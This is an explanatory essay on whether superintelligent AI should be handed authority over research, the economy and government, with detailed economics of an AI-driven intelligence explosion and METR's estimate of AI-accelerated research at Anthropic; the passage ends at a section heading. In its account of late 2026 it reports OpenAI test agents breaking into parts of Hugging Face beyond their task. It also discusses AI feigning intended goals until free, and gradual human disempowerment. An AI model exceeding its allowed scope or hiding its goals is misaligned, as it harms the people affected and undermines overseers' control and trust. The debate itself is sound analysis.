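# Would superintelligent AI manage research, the economy and social life better than humans?

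## What is claimed, and what would have to be true

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) believe that future systems will run research, industry and government better than people do, and that people should then let them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, gave the reasoning that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical, once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Proponents say, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people ought to drive far less, or stop.

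Mills attributed this thinking to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. She also described a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, pass authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Amodei's view that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, rejects the denial and argues that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports such a transfer.

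Estimates of how many people hold this view are guesses. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, put the share at 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies, and higher among people in core roles inside them. She had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, and her figure is an informed impression rather than a survey result. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, despises what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people agree on this future because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. People in this debate often slide between the forecast that AI will govern and the judgment that it should, although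 the two need different support.

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all kinds of intellectual work. A program that is better than every mathematician but cannot draw up a nursing rota would not qualify. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), points out that a system can be very useful or very dangerous well before it reaches that level, as soon as it surpasses people at enough things. Much of the argument about AI management therefore applies to systems short of superintelligence.

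Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Teslo's definition includes a prediction that this process will continue until it produces a superintelligence beyond human control, but it could also slow down and level off.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend it to pursue. Pachocki distinguishes two kinds. Goal alignment means the AI tries to accomplish the goal someone has set it. Value alignment means it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or in conflict, or when it meets a situation unlike anything in its training. Goal alignment can be mostly enough for an AI that fills orders for a hospital, but an AI that decides what the hospital is for needs value alignment.

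Delegation is giving AI a task or decision that people can check and take back. Handover is giving AI lasting authority over society's direction, because people expect it to serve human interests better than they would themselves. Some writers use the term "handoff", but its meaning varies. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) uses it for the process by which humans give AI systems significant decision-making power, which could cover either. Amodei complained that the November reporting blurred the line between delegation and handover. According to Castro, he distinguishes an AI that governs society from one that completes a particular job from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mowshowitz, a critic of handover, makes the same objection in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026). He writes that of course AIs get some decision-making power, and that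 his own coding assistant was exercising it as he wrote.

Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers even if human interests suffer. Critics often lump it together with handover, but the essayist Scott Alexander separates the two. As Parekh (2026) summarises the difference in *AI*, supporters of handover still put human interests first and think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Successionism proper has few adherents. Teslo cites the writer Ginevra Davis, who describes humans as an intermediary step towards the machines. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label obscures a larger group of people who reject rule by separate machines but want transformed, machine-merged descendants to supplant the biological species. The argument for handover, unlike the views of these two groups, depends on showing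 that AI would manage human affairs well for the humans concerned.

### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a process of recursive self-improvement in which each round comes faster than the last. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: any intellect that far outperforms humans in nearly every domain of interest. This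 definition leaves open what such an intellect would want, and much of the book is about the harm its goals could cause.

From 2024, the heads of the AI companies published their own essays on the subject, including *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei. Amodei's essay described one possible future economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps using a standard derived from human values. Altman later wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the least likely part of the work was done. The tone of the 2026 essays is more worried. Amodei wrote *The Adolescence of Technology* in January and by early December was proposing legislation to pace AI development. Pachocki strongly expects that the current speed of progress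 could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, and in the same essay calls for extreme caution and international coordination.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for handover needs all of the following.

1. AI will come to exceed humans in intellectual work, probably by improving itself.
2. More intelligence yields better management of research, firms, economies and public services.
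3. The AI would pursue what people want.
4. Better results justify giving it authority.
5. The transfer of authority would be safe, or people could undo it.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If the first premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each later one has an 80 per cent chance if those before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent.

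If the first premise is false, AI remains a collection of excellent specialist tools and nobody has a reason to give it general authority. In *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extinction from AI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) defend the premise on the grounds that when people automate an intellectual task, computers usually go far past human level. In the board game Go, AI took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is an easy case because it has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. The clause about self-improvement is less essential than it looks. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems are increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, and that some observers take this as a sign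 that the research will be fully automated. If those observers are wrong, human researchers might still reach superintelligence, but later, which would leave more time to examine the other four premises.

The second premise gets less scrutiny than it should. If it is false, a superintelligence could settle deep questions in mathematics and still allocate hospital beds little better than a competent administrator does, because nobody had collected the necessary facts, new buildings take years to put up, or people disagree over which patients come first. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), argue that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at roughly human level, does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. Pachocki gives a technical reason for doubt, which is that current training methods generally improve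 abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. Good management depends mostly on abilities that are hard to quantify. Ball gives a historical reason. If people who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago had been told what AI can do today, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. But institutions may be slow to adopt what already works, and Ball concedes, in The Harvard Crimson's account, that his view could prove wrong if autonomous AI companies start to outperform human ones.

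A failure of the third premise does more damage than a failure of the first two, because the more competent a misaligned AI is, the more fully it achieves its own goals at the expense of the people it manages. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligent systems built with today's methods would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction to follow. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds gaps in that reasoning. She argues that an AI's goals need only come close enough to human values, since humans also differ in their values and nobody regards government by somewhat different humans as the end of the world. Image generators learned to draw faces without leaving off the nose, and an AI might learn human values about as well. She adds that this would fail if a system understood its situation and only pretended to have the intended goals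 until it was free to act on its own. Nobody knows how close to human values an AI's goals would have to be. Pachocki judges that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Before handing over control, people would also have to know that the AI was aligned, and Teslo doubts that they ever could.

Premise four concerns legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others. A person can accept the first three premises and still deny that good decisions confer this right. Amodei argues along these lines in the reply that Castro describes, comparing AI rule with autocracy. Even if a centralised authority decided things more efficiently, he says, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. The analogy with self-driving cars is limited because nearly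 everyone wants fewer crashes and the passenger still chooses the destination, whereas much of government is deciding which goals to pursue. If this premise fails, AI can still advise and carry out instructions on a vast scale, but somebody else has to hold the authority.

The last premise, that people can take authority back, matters because it would let them recover from mistakes about the AI's skill or goals, provided they notice in time. If they can't take it back, those mistakes become permanent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible even if no AI plots to seize power. On their account, economies and states have served human interests because they needed human participation. Once machines do the work and make the decisions more competitively, that need disappears, along with the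 pressure to serve people, and institutions that resist the change lose out to those that embrace it.

Some people accept handover without relying on the fourth premise, because they think handover is the least bad outcome left. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it was not what he preferred, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence exists. Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, says the companies have no worked-out alternative. He says the only plan he knows of that avoids handover, or something at least as bad, is not to build superintelligent AI. This view may be right about the strategic situation, but it is no reason to think that AI would manage society better than people do.

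### Four degrees of AI management

"AI running a hospital" could describe very different arrangements. Take an imaginary public hospital with 400 million dollars to spend next year.

In the first arrangement, the AI gives advice. It forecasts admissions, proposes how to divide the budget between surgery, emergency care and other departments, and explains its reasons. The finance committee then decides how much of the proposal to adopt.

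The second is execution under review. The committee sets the budget, and the AI carries it out by ordering supplies, filling shifts and moving money between accounts within fixed limits. Staff inspect the records and reverse any actions they dislike.

The next arrangement lets the AI decide, subject to a human veto. The AI writes the budget, and the board has, say, fourteen days to block it. If the board does nothing, the budget now takes effect.

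The fourth arrangement is authority that cannot be revoked. The AI sets the budget, and no board, minister or court can overrule or replace it. This is handover on a small scale, while the other three arrangements are forms of delegation.

The veto is the least stable of the four. A board that cannot follow a budget of several thousand interlocking decisions will approve it every year. After ten years the board would still hold its veto on paper, but it may have no staff left who could write another budget. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar loss across a whole civilisation. In remarks that Castro reports, he imagines people who no longer understand finance, politics or science, while systems they cannot grasp control the world.

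Evidence for a lower degree does not by itself support a higher one. Suppose the hospital takes the AI's advice for five years and waiting times fall. The AI and the committee produced that result together, and the committee rejected the bad proposals before they could do harm. Five good years of execution show that the AI carries out a budget someone else chose, but they are little evidence of what it would choose. A good record under a veto comes from a system that people could still overrule, and Pachocki considers it crucial that future AIs hold to human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them. A trial of the fourth degree would settle the question, but nobody can run one and keep the power to stop it. The self-driving car argument rests on evidence from cars that people can recall, but its conclusion, applied to government, extends to the highest degree.

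### What AI could do at the end of 2026

Pachocki writes that by the autumn of 2026 AI systems could operate computers, work with people and each other, and carry out research projects. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's codebase in September. In October, AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure, and *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent worldwide effort to strengthen software security in response. Mills reports that breakthroughs in mathematics persuaded insiders that superintelligence was imminent. Progress was uneven, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, highly intelligent but in many ways less useful than before. The systems also did not always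 keep to the work people gave them. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pachocki writes that the agents respected the boundary of not trying to trick people, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them.

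## How AI that does AI research could speed up its own progress

I. J. Good's account of machines that design better machines gave no way to tell whether the process would keep accelerating or slow down. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its existing intelligence to produce more. Economists have since built a quantitative model of this question. Its numbers are poor, but governments are being pressed to act on them. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion.

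### The loop

Suppose an AI company has enough chips to run 10,000 copies of a model that does a researcher's work. The copies look for better software, such as a training method that needs less computation, and they find a change that halves the computation each copy uses. Without buying more chips, the company can now run 20,000 copies, or 10,000 better ones, and use them to look for the next improvement.

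According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two feedback loops besides the software one. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more of them. Most of the dispute is about the software loop, which needs only existing data centres, whereas the other two need new factories. The software loop could therefore run faster and leave governments less time to respond.

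Diminishing returns slow the feedback loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A company can make each of these gains only once. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

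### The model

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much research work a chip can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. The standard equation is

growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers gets less than twice as much done, for example because they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces.

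While humans do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does it on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to S, because better software means more or better AI researchers. Replacing R with S turns the right-hand side into c · S^(λ−β), so as S rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of effort adds more than enough research capacity for the next doubling if r is above 1, and too little if r is below 1.

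If β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before when λ is 1.2, and 1.23 times as long when λ is 0.7.

| | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.7 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 14.8 months |
| 3rd doubling | 9.1 months | 18.2 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 78 months |
| All ten together | 70 months | 363 months |

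Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes just under six years in the left-hand column and thirty years in the right-hand one. Both start at the same speed, so an observer might not be able to tell them apart for the first year or two.

The doublings in the left-hand column also shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 93 months, a sign that the equation has stopped describing anything real. The fiftieth doubling would take about ten hours, too short for many experiments, and software would by then be around a million billion times as efficient as at the start. A program needs some minimum number of operations to do its job, however well it is written. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes the general point that simplified models predict infinite progress, while real progress would eventually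 hit effective limits. As software nears those limits, β rises, r drops below 1 and the curve levels off.

Nobody knows how far off those limits are. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss an estimate based on an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's, learning for a million years. Tillman doubts the estimate because it extrapolates a long way from Chinchilla scaling, a rule about today's models. The premise about superintelligence holds if AI progress levels off well above human ability.

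r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. Tadepalli, like many economists, assumes that λ cannot exceed 1. An r of 1.2 could then come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, and each doubling would take 0.93 times as long as the last. The series would converge at about 179 months instead of 93. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore counts three kinds of cases as self-improvement: explosions, cases in which progress speeds up only by some multiple, and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

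### Estimates of r

If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, and research staff at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. That makes r 1.07, so doubling cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the 2 times needed to keep the loop going.

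Other estimates of r use different kinds of software. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought divided the rate of improvement in several fields of software by the growth of research in those fields. They put r between 1 and 4 and concluded that an explosion was plausible. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, had obtained a lower figure from computer chess. Davidson and Houlden used computer vision, the field in which programs learn to recognise images, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill covered both vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025).

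| Estimate | Software studied | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

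Most of the central values are a little above 1, and most of the ranges reach well below it. The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same Epoch AI estimates. Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise, and they want AI companies and researchers to run experiments instead of further analysing historical trends.

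Measuring research input by staff numbers alone creates a further problem. Laboratories also gained chips over these years, so dividing software progress by staff growth counts any progress the extra chips made possible as the result of added staff. If the chips mattered much, the true r is lower than the calculated value.

Tadepalli also questions whether a single number for returns is enough. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip yields on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit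 overall progress. When capability improves alone, the company spreads the same computing power over more tasks and gains no extra workers. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

Capability seems more likely than efficiency to meet its condition, with estimated returns of 3.45 against the 1.07 in the table, though the range for capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. The simulation is more useful for showing that people would need to find out how fast efficiency improves. An explosion never happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.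 Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Sceptics often point to the record of research in general. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues looked across industries, products and firms and found that research effort had risen substantially nearly everywhere while output per researcher had fallen sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

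The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked for the same pattern in AI in their November 2026 essay *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (summarised in Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the one before. From an economic model of the loop, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Two months earlier, Naam (2026) had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that each gain in AI ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money.

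These findings establish that β is above zero, which people who expect an explosion already assume. To rule out an explosion, β would have to be larger than λ. Moore's Law shows that β can be above zero and still be much smaller than λ. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about twenty times over the four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing the doublings in density by the doublings in researchers gives an r of nearly 5. Ideas for better chips got much harder to find, but each doubling of research still produced several doublings of density. This did not lead to an explosion because a denser chip could not do the work of a chip engineer. The rising effort needed for progress in AI research is therefore weak evidence against an explosion until someone measures how fast it rises relative to the gains.

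### The computing bottleneck

The argument so far leaves out experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run tests.

Economists describe such a situation with a constant-elasticity formula. Let K be computing power for experiments, L the amount of thinking, and give them equal weights:

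research output = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. If computing power (K) and thinking (L) are both 1, output is 1. With ten times as much thinking and the same chips, output is 1.82, and with a hundred times as much it is 1.98. With unlimited thinking it reaches 2, so the company would work twice as fast as before.

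The ceiling depends heavily on σ. Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) works through values of σ that economists have estimated in other industries.

| Elasticity σ | ρ | Fastest possible progress on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times the present speed |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | about 6 times |
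| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | no ceiling |

Epoch AI's researchers pointed to an elasticity of about 0.7 in American manufacturing and argued that a similar elasticity in AI research would stop a software explosion early. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again, however high r was at the start.

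An elasticity of exactly 1 imposes no ceiling, but it still makes the loop harder to sustain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this elasticity and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because pay makes up around 70 per cent of American research spending. Doubling the thinking then raises research effort by only about 62 per cent, and r has to exceed roughly 1.43 for progress to accelerate. In the table of estimates, only the central value for language models is that high.

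Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ inside AI companies using figures on staff, pay, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computation became far cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computation per employee, the two can probably substitute for each other. The estimate was 2.58, which is high enough that chips would not be a bottleneck. It means that when pay rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation, companies raised computation per employee by about 2.6 per cent.

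But a new idea may need an experiment on a model close to the size of the best current ones, and each such experiment takes more computing power than it used to because those models have grown so fast. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with the number of these near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing power, and estimated the elasticity at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more thinking produces no progress without more large experiments.

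So the same data support both no bottleneck and a total one, and neither result is solid. The study has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of the pay data had to come from job advertisements and salary websites. The largest guess is that computing power for research was a third of computing power for training in every company and every year, which Whitfill and Wu based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the −0.10 estimate badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate is weak because accounting for the size of the largest models reversed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure.

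Davidson's note came out four months before their paper, but several of the note's arguments apply to the paper. More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for experiments as well as for thinking, so an AI company could do more of both on the same chips. Someone who accepts the estimate of −0.10 will answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell over the previous ten years. Software progress did not slow in that time. This is a good argument against an elasticity of zero, unless progress in those years was limited by the number of researchers rather than the number of experiments. It is a weaker argument against a value such as 0.7.

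He also expects AI researchers to learn more from small experiments. Tillman and Davidson later discussed the problem that some of the most important inventions show their benefits only at large scale. One example is the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. A thousand tests on tiny models might have led researchers to discard it.

Another reply is that Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as alike, whereas the loop is supposed to produce smarter and faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern AI research itself. The manufacturing elasticities come from factories where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a millionfold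 increase in thinking is a very large extrapolation.

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, so chips would hardly slow an explosion at first but might well slow it later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could bring a 100,000-fold gain in effective training computation in under a year. So although he is one of the better-known defenders of the idea, he thinks an explosion of this size probably won't happen.

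### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes a more ambitious claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such extraordinary growth would require extraordinary evidence, and he thinks that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, who made the most careful cases for it, did not supply it. He also gives three reasons to doubt the claim: ideas become harder to find, one slow step tends to hold up a whole process, and computing has physical limits.

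He also objects that intelligence may not improve exponentially even if software and hardware do, a possibility that r does not capture. In chess and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. An explosion in S could then produce only a modest rise in what the AI can do.

How much a steady improvement matters depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a player with a lead of 400 Elo points can expect to score about ten times as much as the weaker player, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. A linear climb in Elo therefore took chess programs from losing to the world champion to being unbeatable by any human. In weather forecasting, by contrast, more computing power extends the useful range of forecasts slowly, because small measurement errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Management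 probably includes tasks of both kinds.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose argument Smith also summarises, thinks AI research is like chess and mathematics. He says that wherever people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years, and that the results of AI research can be checked too. This is a serious reply about AI research, and AI's recent results in mathematics support it, but it doesn't apply to work whose results take years to appear.

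Thorstad's demand for evidence still applies to anyone who is confident of an explosion, because estimates of r that fall on both sides of 1 are not extraordinary evidence. But the case for handover needs a weaker claim than the hypothesis he attacks. A few years of faster progress followed by a plateau might be enough.

### One mind or the whole economy

In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016), the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects to the idea of a mind improving itself. He argues that humanity's ability to achieve its goals lies mostly outside individual heads, in tools, accumulated knowledge and the cooperation of millions of specialists. No person or single firm could make a modern computer from raw materials. Progress in AI has depended on the same network, including chip factories, power stations, instrument makers and mathematicians who never thought about AI. On this view, a brilliant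 AI would be one more contributor. It could speed up progress, but the rest of the economy would limit how much, and the resulting growth would be spread over many places.

The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that innovations come as closely bunched as they do in the usual story of a local explosion. He describes that story in a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces. A small team with tiny resources by global standards finds one big software innovation, then a string of related ones, and soon its AI is better at key tasks than the rest of the world put together.

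A defender of the software loop can accept most of this. The economy has already delivered the chips, the electricity and the mathematics, and the argument for the loop concerns only what AI could do with them in the next year or two. The leading AI companies are no longer small teams with tiny resources. And a million copies of an AI can divide up their work, specialise and check each other, so the "one mind" of the objection might be a large organisation. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like this. They reject the idea of a single giant mind improving itself and expect growth in AI to be plural, social and entangled with people.

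Vinding's argument is stronger when applied to knowledge that a data centre lacks. AI researchers can test a faster training method on their own chips, but they can't learn from inside a data centre how a hospital ward runs at night or why a supplier stopped answering the phone. An AI that does well in the laboratory might therefore do badly outside it. Davidson thinks that such shortages of data wouldn't stop an explosion. He may be right about AI research, where the researchers already have most of the data. But even if software improved a thousandfold, factories and clinical trials would run at close to their old speed.

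## How far AI has sped up AI research so far

In the autumn of 2026, evidence appeared on whether AI was speeding up AI development at three of the companies that use it most. An outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. OpenAI reported that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were completing twice as large a share of short research tasks as in the spring. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Each finding concerns a different quantity, so they conflict less than they seem to.

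### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

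The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The comparison includes models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support an argument for a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change in pace looks more likely.

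The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only doubt about each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how difficulty is spread across the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including all developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", but METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

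METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026. If that is right, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with 1.9 times from all causes together. At the bottom of the range, where the total is 1.1 times, the same share amounts to a speed-up of 8 per cent. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the change came from AI.

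Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that confidential details could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public and gains from appearing to accelerate.

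Anthropic's earlier public statements, however, were more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. A company trying to inflate the figure would be unlikely to publish the lower one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers still have to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

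News coverage also made the finding sound broader than it is. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, because a test can only contain questions with clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. Such tests can measure whether a model repairs a faulty program, but not whether it notices that the program wasn't worth writing or makes a good decision about closing a hospital ward.

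The tests are also becoming too easy. Anthropic's best models already answer most of the questions correctly, so further progress barely raises their scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports the same problem with public models, whose research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Why more code need not mean much faster progress

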